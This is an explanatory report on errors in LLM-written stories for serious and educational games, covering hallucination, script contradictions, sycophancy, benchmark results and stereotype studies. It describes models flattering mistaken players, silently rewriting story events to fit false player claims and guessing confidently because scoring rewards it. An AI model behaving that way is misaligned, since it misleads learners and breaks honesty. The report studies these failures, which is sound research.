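# Hallucination, bias and misinformation in LLM-generated stories for serious and educational games

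## What is an LLM-written game story, and what counts as an error in one?

A serious game is a game whose main purpose is to teach, train or inform. Armies, hospitals, companies and schools use them, and an educational game is a serious game for pupils or students. Tripathi and Kapralos (2026), in *AI-Enabled Serious Games*, report learning benefits in healthcare, defence and education. They also report that having to write every scenario in advance has been a problem for decades. One scenario takes many hours of work, learners may exhaust it after a few repetitions, and its stock feedback doesn't address what each player has misunderstood.

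A growing number of developers use a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text, to do part of this writing. Its makers first train it on a large collection of web pages, encyclopedic text and computer code, then train it further to follow instructions, sometimes with feedback from people. The program writes one word or word fragment at a time. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next word or fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, so the same question can get different answers on different runs.

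In a game, "the text so far" usually includes the conversation up to that point, along with the designers' instructions, a description of the character and a summary of the current situation, which the player never sees. It may also include some or all of the authored script, meaning the facts, characters and events that the designers have fixed. Tying the model's output to approved material in this way is called grounding. But the prediction loop does not compare a finished sentence with the world or the script unless the developers add a step that does.

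### Where the model enters the game

In the most cautious arrangement, the model writes the story before play. Rogosch and Schrader (2026), in *AI-Generated Interactive Fiction for Educational Use*, tested short text adventures about media technology, such as JPEG compression, from a pipeline called SINE. An LLM writes a branching story around a piece of teaching content, and the pipeline then runs automatic checks and repairs. Of 60 planned stories, 48 passed the filters. *MedGame* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) turns a fixed clinical case into a storyline with decision points, so the case file can serve as the script. A teacher can read every line of a finished story, though not everyone does. Rogosch, for example, judged the softer criteria on a small sample of stories while tuning SINE's prompts, and software did the final filtering.

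A model can also voice a non-player character (NPC), that is, any character whom no player controls. Hsu (2026), in *A generative AI driven interactive narrative serious game for stress relief*, built Reverie, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 voices a gentle, therapist-like NPC. This is live generation: the model writes during play, and no person has read the text beforehand. Each reply in Reverie comes with a score for what the player has just typed:

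Score = S × D × min(V, 10), where V = 1 + F × (C + E + P)

C measures how well the player has replaced an irrational thought with a more balanced one, E how engaged the answer is, and P how far it improves on the previous answer, each from 0 to 5. F drops to 0 if the answer is off-topic or perfunctory. D is 0.8, 1 or 1.2 depending on the question's difficulty, and S drops to 0 if the player writes something that suggests serious risk, such as self-harm. A lazy answer to a medium-difficulty question therefore earns 1 point and a thoughtful one up to 10. A scene ends when the points reach a threshold, so a misjudged answer affects the course of the game as well as its text.

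The model has more freedom when it acts as game master, the person in a tabletop role-playing game who narrates the world and decides what the players' actions lead to. *Game-Master LLMs for Task-Based Role-Play* (Tahmasbi, Esrafilian and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to run a spoken fantasy adventure that teaches English slang to international students. At each of twelve turns, the model receives the game state, the cast, the player's chosen hero and five target phrases. It returns the next piece of story, the next state and the next character to speak. The players' paths branch, but they all converge at a checkpoint before each new phase. *GenQuest* (Wang, Labib and colleagues, 2025), a text adventure for learners of English, uses similar checkpoints, but an LLM also writes the outline of milestones. Much of the script in such a game is what the model has already established.

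Finally, a model can judge players' free-text answers. Isaza-Giraldo, Bala and Pereira (2025), in *Meta-Evaluating Local LLMs*, are developing En-join, a game about communities that share solar power. The player types a solution to a neighbour's problem, and the model replies in character, starting with "Success!" or "Fail". The only guidance it gets for judging is that good solutions are effective and pro-social. To test this, an energy expert sorted 18 prepared answers into nine that should pass and nine that should fail, and the developers ran five small models on each answer 20 times. Accuracy ranged from 53% to 79%, where guessing would give 50%. Phi-4, the most accurate of the five, misjudged "Play acoustic guitar" as an answer to a question about which evening activities could move to the sunny hours. These were models from early 2025, small enough to run on a player's own computer,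 so the results don't show how a large current model would score.

### How common these uses are

Mapping studies, which sort and count published research, give a rough picture. Yang, Kleinman and Harteveld (2024), in *GPT for Games*, found 177 papers up to the end of 2024 that used OpenAI's GPT models in connection with games, 122 of them from 2024 alone. The categories that concern stories and players look like this (a few papers count twice):

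| What the model does | Papers |
|---|---|
| Helps designers write scenarios | 23 |
| Writes stories or other text during play | 25 |
| Creates or voices characters | 18 |
| Takes turns with the player in telling a story | 29 |
| Gives players feedback and guidance | 20 |
| Assists a game master, or acts as one | 3 |

All 20 feedback papers date from 2024, and many are about educational games. Judging free-text answers has no separate row, and feedback is the closest match. The counts cover published papers, so they show what researchers were trying out but are weak evidence of what schools or hospitals were using.

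*LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (Mian, Bradbury and colleagues, 2026) examines 42 studies of NPCs from 2023 to 2026 and cites only five as serious games or training simulators. Three of the 42 generated text before play. Twenty-nine systems gave the model some summary of the game world, while six used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) or a similar lookup, which finds relevant passages and gives them to the model before it writes. Hallucination was the most frequent safety concern (13 papers), followed by bias (11), yet only two systems had a working guardrail, a component that checks or blocks output during play. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates AI that designs games from AI that generates content at runtime, and considers sustained adaptation during play less well established than AI that plays games within fixed rules. So researchers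 have built many systems but measured them rather little, and much of the measurement comes from entertainment games and research demonstrations.

### Four things that can look like errors

Counting hallucinations requires a clear definition. *Emerging Practices in LLM-integrated Game Writing* (Sezen and Sezen, 2025) lists hallucination and narrative incoherence as separate problems, but other writers use "hallucination" for both. The broader sense works better for games. In this sense, a hallucination is generated content that the game presents as correct but that is false or contradicts the authored script. These two errors have different remedies.

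In a hypothetical triage game, the player is a nurse who decides which patients need care first. A feverish man in the waiting room has just returned from a malaria region, which is the one fact about him that the designers have fixed. The learning goal (what the player should know or be able to do afterwards) is to ask every feverish patient about recent travel. An LLM voices the patient, his sister and a senior nurse who mentors the player.

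The player asks about travel, and the patient replies that he has not left the country in years. This is a script error, a statement that contradicts the authored script or what the game has already established. Checking a medical textbook would not reveal it, because the patient is fictional and the designers decided his travel history. The error still does harm, because the player asked the right question and got an answer that pointed away from malaria.

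Later the mentor says that malaria spreads by touch, when mosquitoes actually carry the parasite from one person to the next. This is a factual error, a statement in the story that is unintentionally false about the real world. A checker cannot catch it by consulting the script unless the designers wrote down how malaria spreads, which they may well have thought too obvious to include. If the player had suggested touch first and the mentor had agreed, the error would also be a case of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong.

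Now the sister refuses to hold her brother's hand, because she too believes that malaria spreads by touch. The designers planned this mistake for the player to correct, so it is an intended falsehood, like a suspect's lies in a detective game. Her sentence may be identical to the mentor's, but the two differ in who is speaking, what the designers planned and what the game does next. A program that compares single sentences with a medical reference cannot detect these differences. Similarly, the patient's denial of his trip would have been correct behaviour if the designers had decided that he hides it until the player asks twice.

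Bias is harder to see because it need not involve a false statement. It is a systematic difference in how stories portray or address groups of people. Suppose the script doesn't say why a patient skipped his malaria tablets, so the model supplies a reason. He may have forgotten them or been unable to afford them, and either reason is believable. But if the model makes patients from one ethnic group careless in 60 of 100 sessions and other patients careless in 20 of 100, the game teaches future nurses to blame patients from that group. An individual player would not notice this, but someone who read all 200 sessions could. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, point to one likely source, training text in which Western and English-speaking cultures are heavily over-represented.

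A player of one SINE story complained of being suddenly "teleported from a museum to a radio station", where new characters praised the player for earlier deeds they had not witnessed. This is a script error in text written before play, so writing a story in advance does not by itself prevent such errors. Rogosch and Schrader's 22 participants rated the stories 4.11 out of 5 for clarity but only 2.92 for how well they fit the teaching content. Most of the complaints about fit concerned characters who had no reason to ask quiz questions. Only two of the ten participants who left comments described abrupt jumps, but those two gave the lowest coherence ratings in the sample. Wang and colleagues' GenQuest pilot with nine students also drew reports of logical inconsistencies between branches of the story.

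Some games include false statements on purpose. Yang and colleagues describe an educational game in which GPT wrote the wrong options for multiple-choice questions while students played. The designers wanted these options to be false, so an option that happened to be true would be an error. In another game in their review, about how players perceive deception, the designers deliberately kept some of the model's hallucinations in the story, which made them intended falsehoods even though the text stayed the same.

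### Why a game needs its own standard

Users of a search tool can reasonably expect every statement to have a source, but most of the triage game's story has none. The designers want the model to invent details such as the patient's name, his worry about missing work and his sister's temper, because they hoped to save themselves that work. An invented detail is an error only when it contradicts the script or presents something false about the world as true. Taillandier and colleagues rank serious games among the most promising uses of LLM-driven characters, because plausible storytelling matters more there than exact correspondence with real behaviour, provided that guardrails against factual hallucination stay in place. Mian and colleagues found two guardrails in 42 systems, which suggests that few prototypes have met this condition.

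Entertainment games can tolerate more errors. Sezen and Sezen studied players' reviews of *InWorld Origins*, a detective demo with LLM-driven characters, and found that several reviewers enjoyed pushing the characters into unexpected replies, including ones that broke the story. Part of the fun was player autonomy, meaning the player's sense of acting by choice and real power to affect what happens. Designers of serious games want players to have autonomy too, but they also want them to use what they learn outside the game. Tahmasbi and colleagues tested their 14 students again a week after play to see whether they remembered the slang. If the game master had used a phrase in the wrong sense, a student might later have used it that way with a colleague. A nurse who leaves the triage game believing that malaria is contagious may isolate the wrong patient.

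Such a belief is misinformation, which is false or misleading content presented as true, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Disinformation is misinformation spread with intent to deceive. The mentor's remark about touch is misinformation but not disinformation, because the designers wanted to teach the opposite and nobody intended the model's error. A company that commissioned a training game to play down the side effects of its own drug would be spreading disinformation, even if an LLM wrote every word.

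The sister's myth is neither, as long as someone corrects it. This could be the player during the game, or a teacher in a debriefing, the guided discussion after play that connects the game to the real world and corrects mistakes. If a student leaves before the correction, the designers' planned falsehood may misinform that student.

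## Why do generated stories depart from the facts and from their own script?

The mentor in the triage game taught that malaria spreads by touch, although nobody intended it to. Such errors arise partly from how companies train language models, before a game developer writes any instructions. They also arise because the model has to stay in a role, respond to whatever the player types and keep a long story in order.

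### Guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces factual errors to both stages of a model's training. In the first stage, a model can learn spelling and grammar because their patterns recur constantly in the training text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot infer one that was missing from that text. The researchers, most of whom work at OpenAI, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

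Their proof goes by way of an easier task, sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Any language model can do this, because one can read off the probability it gives to each statement and count the likelier ones as valid. If a model often sorts wrongly, it must also be giving a good deal of probability to errors, and it will sometimes write them. Its error rate in writing is at least roughly twice its error rate in sorting. This assumes that possible errors far outnumber valid answers (a birthday has 364 wrong dates) and that the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match the actual frequencies. For facts without a pattern, a simpler bound follows:

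Share of such facts the model gets wrong ≳ share that appear exactly once in the training text

The number of facts that appear only once in the training text indicates how many others don't appear at all, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors. Capitals of countries appear often, and models rarely get them wrong.

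Suppose the triage game is set in a real hospital and the player asks the mentor when the old fever ward closed. If only one newspaper article in the training text reported the closure, the model will probably make up a plausible year. The game's own script is an extreme case because its facts appear nowhere in the training text. If the developers leave the patient's trip out of the model's instructions, the model can only guess whether he travelled.

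The second stage of training should remove such guesses but removes only some. Kalai and colleagues blame the rest on the exam-like tests that developers use to tune and compare their models. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can gain a point but never lose one. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Human feedback may also encourage guessing. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people who rate answers often prefer confident ones to hedged ones, and a model trained on their ratings learns that preference.

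A later experiment shows how such scoring puts cautious models at a disadvantage. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) put 4,326 factual questions to four leading models, with and without a precaution in which the model answers twice and withholds its answer if the two disagree. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the precaution cut wrong answers from about 28% of the questions to 9%, but it also cut right answers from 71% to 61%. A ranking that counts only right answers would therefore put the more careful version lower. The researchers propose stating the penalty for errors in the question, so that the model can guess when guessing is harmless and hold back when it isn't. Game developers could write such a penalty into their instructions too, although the experiment covered only quiz questions.

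Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject this account and blame the model's architecture. They argue that a model extends patterns of words without any access to the world and must always produce some continuation, so it can only guess. Better incentives will change its style but not its reliability. In their view, hallucination can be stopped only by an outside component that checks each claim against a store of facts and blocks the claims that fail.

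Text prediction does not seem to make hallucination unavoidable, because a model can also continue a text with "I don't know", and training affects how often it does. In one factual test, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters of them wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini declines many of the questions and makes far fewer errors, though it also gives slightly fewer right answers. Kalai and colleagues add that a program with a fixed list of answers, which says "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate, but such a program could hardly play a character such as a frightened patient. For models with open-ended output, *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that none can be free of errors on every possible input, so developers can expect to reduce hallucinations but not eliminate them.

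A model may invent a detail because it lacks the fact or because its training rewarded answering anyway, and *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that researchers have not yet separated these two causes. Kalai and colleagues name both but do not separate them by experiment. Game developers would benefit from knowing which cause dominates, because they can supply a missing fact in the instructions, but a habit of answering anyway will also spoil replies to questions nobody foresaw.

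Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* objects that a more hesitant chatbot would be worse to use. This is less of a problem in games, where a character can be ignorant and still be believable. A patient does not know his own blood count, and an unsure nurse can send the player to a doctor.

### Instructions that invite invention

Kalai and colleagues exempt requests for fiction from the aim of avoiding confident falsehoods. Every game with a generated story relies on such a request, often in strong terms. The instructions for *ROBOPSY PL[AI]* (2025), a game about the murder of the philosopher Moritz Schlick in Vienna in 1936, begin: "Stop being an AI model. Our interaction is imaginary." They also call for lifelike surroundings, characters who can get emotional, and the factors that could have led to the murder. The word "imaginary" covers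 the historical murder as well as the player's fictional arrival in a telephone booth.

In the triage game, the instructions might tell the model to speak as a nurse with thirty years on the ward and never to leave the role. If the player asks how many malaria patients the ward treated last year, the model will most likely give a number, because a nurse with that experience would have a rough idea. The model has no figures, but saying so would not fit the character.

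Prompts written for entertainment can carry this problem into teaching. The detective game in *Symbolically Scaffolded Play* (2025) deliberately favors believable replies over accurate ones, which suits a game where players succeed by reasoning well and no single answer is correct. A medical game that reused this kind of prompt would also favor believability over accuracy. The case against role-play instructions is weaker than the case about guessing, because it rests on how prediction works and on examples like these. Measuring the effect would require asking a model the same questions in and out of character and counting the errors.

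### Agreement with a mistaken player

Sycophancy also comes from the second stage of training. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* attributes it to learning from human feedback, and *The System Hallucination Scale* notes that human raters prefer responses that agree with them. A model trained on their judgments therefore learns to agree with users.

Suppose the player tells the mentor, "You said he's been at home all year, so I'll skip the travel question." The mentor never said this. If the model replies "Good thinking, move on", it makes the player's mistake part of the story. The model then predicts every later reply from text that includes the mistake, so the patient may go along with it too.

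In *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe a player who has just learned that the only key is inside a locked room and replies, "I already took the key yesterday." Many models change earlier events in the story to make this true, without saying so. Similarly, a suspect in *Enforcing Narrative Reliability and Epistemic Pacing in LLM-Driven Detective Games* (2026) accepted an interrogator's bluff about who was speaking.

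Players can have this effect without lying. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (2026) tests models that rule on players' actions in a tabletop horror game. It describes the same action in four ways: plainly ("I try to climb the wall"), with a claim of expertise, with an irrelevant reason such as the rough edges of the bricks, and with the risk left out ("I quickly hop over the wall and succeed"). People at a gaming table often talk like this. A trainee nurse who types "I check his history and find nothing unusual" has likewise claimed the result along with the action. A human instructor would ask what the trainee checked, but a model that just continues the story may let the trainee pass without having asked about travel.

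### Losing track of the story

In turn 3 the player gives the feverish man a tablet for his temperature, and in turn 15 the man complains that nobody has given him anything. This contradiction can arise without any pressure from the player. In many systems the state of the world exists only as text, so at every turn the model has to work out from that text who is where and what has already happened. In their review of simulated societies, Taillandier and colleagues find that long runs are especially prone to inconsistency when identity, memory and location depend on retrieved text instead of stored variables.

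*HalluWorld* (2026) separates different versions of this problem by asking a dozen models questions about small grid worlds, chess positions and computer terminal tasks, where a program can always determine the right answer. The leading models made almost no errors about what they could observe directly, but they still made errors about what they had observed earlier and what an action would lead to. None of these settings is a story, but a game master has to recall earlier events and work out the results of actions at almost every turn.

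Ma and colleagues' film-based stories contain plainer cases. In a run based on *Alien*, the record placed the captain on the bridge, but the narrator wrote that he was standing in a doorway and not on the bridge, without explaining how he had moved. In another run, an inflated raft appeared deflated in the next scene. Part of the problem is that such sentences read well, and training to predict the next word does not specifically penalise a contradiction if the sentence is otherwise likely.

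### Saying too much, too early

In a conventional game, designers write each line and decide when the player can reach it. Zeng (2026), in *AI Use in Game Design*, warns that a character voiced by an LLM may reveal information too soon or overlook how far the story has progressed. This probably happens because developers usually have to give the model a secret if they want a character to hide it, and can then rely only on an instruction to keep the character from revealing it.

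Leaks can be subtle. In a run based on *Toy Story*, the narrator wrote that "no sight or sound reveals the presence of Buzz Lightyear" before the player's character had heard of him. The triage patient might similarly reveal his diagnosis by telling the player he is sure he doesn't have malaria. Leaving the diagnosis out of his instructions would prevent this, but the model would then have to invent his symptoms, which might point to a different disease.

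A story can also reveal secrets too early because they appear in the model's training text. In a run based on *Raiders of the Lost Ark*, the narrator used Indiana Jones's complaint about snakes well before the scene that reveals his fear of them, probably because the line is so well known. The same kind of mistake occurs when a historical character knows about later events.

### How long a model keeps to the script

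These film stories come from NCP-Bench, a test that Ma and colleagues built to measure how long a model can narrate without breaking its story (NCP stands for narrative commitment preservation). It contains 100 environments, each made from a film synopsis and one character whom the player takes on. An LLM drafted the specifications, and human experts reviewed every one. Each begins with a fact ledger, a list of what is true at the start, including what the player's character doesn't yet know. A reference plot gives the main steps in order. The commitments are rules that the story must respect, and there are three kinds:

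- An invariant must stay true for part of the story, such as the player remaining undercover until exposed.
- An ordering commitment puts one event before another, such as an alliance before a betrayal.
- An achievement must come about for the run to succeed, such as the player obtaining the evidence.

The average environment has about 17 facts, 12 commitments and 15 plot steps.

The model under test narrates, and a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays a difficult player. This second model sees only what a player would see. Each turn, it types a short action meant to trip up the narrator, such as accusing someone without evidence or trying to skip ahead. Automated auditors, which also run on Gemini 2.5 Flash, then inspect the narrator's reply. The reply has a fact conflict if it contradicts the ledger, a commitment conflict if it breaks one of the rules, and a player-input conflict if it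 ignores what the player tried to do. The narrator may block an action but has to acknowledge it and explain the outcome. If a second check confirms a conflict, the run ends. Otherwise the auditors add the new facts to the ledger, cross out the outdated ones and let play continue, up to 100 turns.

| Narrator | Average turns | Runs with a fact conflict | Runs with a commitment conflict | Runs with a player-input conflict |
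|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.9 | 40% | 24% | 31% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.8 | 64% | 32% | 11% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.8 | 68% | 33% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.9 | 55% | 32% | 23% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 7.9 | 65% | 47% | 12% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.9 | 66% | 54% | 11% |

GPT-5.2 did best, with 42% of its runs still free of conflict after 20 turns. The other 58% include all three kinds of conflict, not only contradictions. The percentages in the table cover whole runs, and they overlap because one reply can contain several kinds of conflict. They also don't show how quickly the runs failed. Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-4o-mini have similar shares of fact conflicts, but Kimi's runs lasted less than three turns on average and GPT-4o-mini's almost 25, so Kimi produced about nine times as many fact conflicts per turn.

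The measurements look fairly reliable. Two other auditor models found fact conflicts in 60% and 67% of GPT-4o-mini's runs, close to the original 64%, though their figures for commitments varied more (26% and 41%, compared with the original 32%). Human experts who reviewed 100 results disputed only four.

Ma and colleagues attribute the failures partly to models having to reconstruct the state of the world from the dialogue. But their narrator's prompt already included the current facts and the commitments, along with an instruction not to accept players' unsupported claims, and the model still contradicted this information. Many game developers also paste a summary of the world into the prompt and rely on the model to follow it, so their games may fail in the same way.

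HiAgent, a separate memory component that runs on GPT-4o-mini and condenses earlier events into summaries, reduced the number of runs with commitment conflicts from 26 to 4. But the number with player-input conflicts rose from 13 to 38, possibly because the summaries lost the details of what the player had done. Fact conflicts hardly changed.

A model can also last many turns without telling much of the story. GPT-5.2 got through only 10% of the plot steps on average, while DeepSeek-V3.2 got through 15% in half as many turns. GPT-5.2 may owe some of its lead to its slow pace, because a narrator that establishes few facts has few to contradict. In the *Iron Man* environment, it lasted 73 turns and reached one of the 13 plot steps. A human author who narrated the same environment reached all 13 in 19 turns without a conflict. That is only one person and one film, but it shows that a narrator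 can accommodate a difficult player and still finish the plot.

### What the figures would mean for a class

Suppose the risk of a conflict is the same at every turn and call it p. The chance of getting through 20 turns is then (1 − p)²⁰, and setting this equal to 0.42 gives:

p = 1 − 0.42^(1/20) ≈ 0.042

So the risk is about 4.2% per turn. If 30 pupils each played 20 turns, about 17 of them (0.58 × 30) would meet a conflict. About a third of the conflicts recorded for GPT-5.2 were ignored actions. If that mix also holds for the first 20 turns, about 12 pupils would see the story contradict a fact or break a plot rule. In a 10-turn game, 10 or 11 of the 30 pupils would still meet a conflict of some kind.

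The constant rate is a simplification. At 4.2% per turn, runs with a limit of 100 turns would last about 23 turns on average, but GPT-5.2's lasted 33. The risk must have been lower for the runs that got past turn 20, perhaps because some films are easier to narrate. If the risk was already falling during the first 20 turns, short games are less safe than calculated.

Ordinary pupils would probably meet fewer conflicts, because most of them are not trying to break the story. Ma and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini with a simulated player who cooperated, and its average run grew from 22 turns to 46. Dividing the number of runs that ended in conflict by all the turns played gives the risk per turn:

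| Simulated player | Runs ending in conflict | Turns played | Risk per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult | 95 | 2,216 | 4.3% |
| Cooperative | 81 | 4,608 | 1.8% |

If cooperation helped GPT-5.2 in the same proportion, about 9 of the 30 pupils would meet a conflict within 20 turns. With the cooperative player, GPT-4o-mini's fact conflicts fell from 2.7% to 1.2% per turn, while its commitment conflicts fell from 1.2% to 0.2%. Commitment conflicts, in which the story breaks its plot rules, therefore seem to come mostly from players who push against the story, whereas the narrator also contradicts facts when the player is helpful. Real classes will fall between the two simulated players, since some pupils will enjoy provoking the characters, as Sezen and Sezen's reviewers did.

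Pupils won't notice every conflict that an auditor records. NCP-Bench also counts a deflated raft the same as a patient who denies his trip, although the denial matters far more. It doesn't test for factual errors, such as the mentor's remark about touch, unless the ledger or the commitments cover them.

GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, and companies have released stronger models since. These may well keep to a script for longer, but the published NCP-Bench results don't include them. *HalluWorld*, from May 2026, found that memory errors persisted in the leading models of that time. Not every game uses a leading model, either. The developers of En-join, the solar-power game, chose small ones.

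## Which stereotypes appear in generated stories, and what reduces them?

Researchers look for biases like the one in the triage game, where patients from one ethnic group were careless more often, by sending a model the same request many times and changing one detail. *Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to bedtime stories in English. Each request specified a storyteller (such as a grandmother or a family doctor), the family's country of origin, and a son or a daughter, but gave no hint of what the child liked. Combining 16 models, 35 countries, 12 storytellers and two genders, with five repetitions each, produced 67,200 requests. Removing refusals and failures left 62,873 stories of roughly 100 to 200 words.

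### Differences too small to see in one story

The researchers counted words from published psychological dictionaries. One lists words of agency, which concern initiative and achievement, and another lists words of communion, which concern warmth and relationships. For each dictionary they calculated a log-rate ratio:

G = ln(rate in stories for sons ÷ rate in stories for daughters)

G is zero if the words are equally common in both, positive if they are more common in the sons' stories and negative if they are more common in the daughters'. Agency words rose from 32.14 per 1,000 words for daughters to 34.88 for sons, while communion words fell from 49.33 to 46.00:

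G(agency) = ln(34.88 ÷ 32.14) ≈ 0.082

G(communion) = ln(46.00 ÷ 49.33) ≈ −0.070

The measure of stereotype alignment subtracts the second from the first:

Alignment = 0.082 − (−0.070) = 0.152

Taking the exponential of 0.152 gives a ratio of 1.16, meaning the sons' stories had about 16% more agency words per communion word than the daughters' stories (0.76 versus 0.65). The last column below compares only stories with the same model, country and storyteller, which gives almost the same result.

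| Words about | Daughters, per 1,000 | Sons, per 1,000 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 32.14 | 34.88 | +8.5% |
| Communion | 49.33 | 46.00 | −6.7% |
| Sociability | 37.77 | 32.31 | −14.4% |
| Ability | 21.08 | 23.82 | +13.0% |
| Assertiveness | 16.45 | 19.56 | +18.9% |
| Family | 4.99 | 4.81 | −3.7% |
| Career | 0.017 | 0.037 | +112.4% |

The career figure looks dramatic but means little. Its dictionary has only eight words, and they turned up about once in every 200 stories.

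All 15 models with enough usable stories leaned the same way, although the estimate for Mistral 7B was too close to zero to be sure of. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the newest models in the test, leaned furthest, with an alignment of 0.402, or about 49% more agency words per communion word for sons. Models with similar scores can differ in which words they change. GPT-4.1 used fewer communion words for sons and hardly changed its agency words, while Gemma 3 12B used more agency words for sons and hardly changed its communion words.

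A parent could not notice these differences in a single 150-word story, because they average about half a word per category and add up only over many stories. Stories for a daughter average 4.8 agency words and 7.4 communion words, and stories for a son average 5.2 and 6.9.

The word counts also cover every character in a story, so a brave sister in a story told to a boy raises the boy's agency count. To see whether readers perceive the same differences, three people compared 50 matched pairs of whole stories. They agreed well with one another (0.76 to 0.80 on most questions, where 1 is perfect agreement). Their judgments of warmth followed the communion counts fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.67. The correlations for agency (0.25), family (0.12) and ability (0.04) were not distinguishable from zero, though 50 pairs may be too few to detect a modest link. Still, the evidence that daughters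 get warmer stories is stronger than the evidence that sons get more active heroes.

### Class, country and plot

Patterns found in English may not hold in other languages. *BIASEDTALES-ML* (Ouyang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used three small open models to write almost 350,000 children's stories in eight languages, varying the child's gender, nationality, religion and social class. In stories by one model, Qwen-3-8B, forests and rivers appeared more often as settings for boys, and kitchens and gardens more often for girls. Words like "diligent" and "market" distinguished stories about working-class families, while "creative" distinguished those about wealthy families.

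Both of the larger models associated girls with care and community in every language. But Llama-3.1-8B's overall pattern in English was very different from its pattern in several other languages, so a developer who translates a game would need to test each version. The smallest model showed almost no gender difference, apparently because it wrote the same generic story for everyone.

This project extends *Biased Tales* (2025) by Rooein and colleagues, whose English stories about children from outside the West dwelt more on tradition than on modern life. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, covered more countries and found tradition in the stories for nearly all of them. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini for 50 stories for each of 236 countries, 11,800 in all, with requests like "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story". Most had the same plot,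 in which someone lives in or returns to a small town, learns that people are losing touch with their heritage, and brings the community back together by organising a festival or something similar.

The stories add national clichés to this plot. Norwegian heroines meet spirits in the forest, and Palestinian stories almost always contain an olive tree. Better local detail would not change the plot itself, which has little room for romance or serious conflict. Rettberg and Wigers suggest that safety training contributes to this, because the subjects that companies teach models to avoid, such as extremism and hate, are also the subjects of many novels. A history game about a civil war might leave out the conflict for the same reason if its designers let a model write the plot.

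However, the study used a deliberately minimal request and only one small model. When a designer supplies the events, the model has much less opportunity to default to a village festival.

### Who helps and who needs help

Many serious games pair someone who knows with someone who needs help, such as a mentor and a trainee or a nurse and a patient. In *Laissez-Faire Harms*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) examined how models fill such roles when the request doesn't mention race or gender. In autumn 2023 they collected 500,000 very short stories from five leading models about learning, labour and love in the United States. Half the requests involved a difference in power, such as a star student who mentors a struggling one, and the rest did not, such as "an American student who excels in science class".

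The researchers inferred gender from pronouns and titles, and race from first names, using the races that Florida voters with each name had reported. About 72% of voters called Maria, for instance, were Latina. The stories about school contained these names:

| Name | Excellent student, no power difference | Star student who helps | Struggling student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 |
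| John | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 |
| Maria | 550 | 364 | 13,580 |
| Juan | 8 | 12 | 2,213 |
| Jamal | 9 | 40 | 211 |
| Ahmed | 0 | 0 | 134 |
| Amari | 176 | 1,251 | 2 |

Shieh and colleagues compare groups by dividing each group's share of the weaker roles by its share of the stronger ones. Each column covers the same number of stories, so the ratio for a single name is its count in weaker roles divided by its count in stronger ones. Maria's ratio is 13,580 ÷ 364, or about 37, and Sarah's is about 0.5. In one story by Claude 2.0, John is the star of the Spanish class and tutors Maria, who has just moved from Mexico and has trouble reading and writing Spanish, her native language.

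Some of the published ratios are far higher, but they rest on very small counts. In Claude's stories, Juan was a struggling student 1,380 times and a star student once, according to Shieh and colleagues, so a second star called Juan would have halved the ratio. Amari, a mostly Black name, goes against the trend, but only because one model, Google's PaLM 2, repeatedly used it for star students. The direction of the overall result is hard to dispute because Maria appears thousands of times. The size of the effect in current models is uncertain because companies have since replaced all five models.

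Gender stereotypes followed a different pattern from racial ones. Female characters were more often the star students, but in stories about work they more often held the weaker position. A developer who tested only classroom scenes could therefore conclude that the model favours women.

### Generated patients

Training games for doctors and nurses need patients, and researchers can compare the patients a model invents with public statistics. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini write 36,000 US patient cases covering 18 conditions. For each condition, they subtracted each demographic group's real share of patients from its share of the generated patients. For example, if 60% of generated HIV patients are Black and the real figure is 40%, the error is +20 percentage points.

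Across the conditions, the median error for Black patients was +44 points with o3-mini and +31 with DeepSeek-R1. An earlier study by Zack and colleagues found +15 with GPT-4. The error for at least one racial group exceeded 20 points in 14 of the 18 conditions with o3-mini and in 16 with DeepSeek-R1. Both models also overrepresented the gender that makes up the majority of a condition's real patients.

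DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and a sample of 20 cases points to a cause. The model noted that a disease was "more prevalent in" some group, then chose a patient from that group without considering any figures. Suppose a disease is three times as common among Black Americans, who make up about 13% of the population. They would then account for about 31% of patients:

(0.13 × 3) ÷ (0.13 × 3 + 0.87) ≈ 0.31

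A model that chooses a Black patient every time overshoots by 69 points, even though it started from a true statement.

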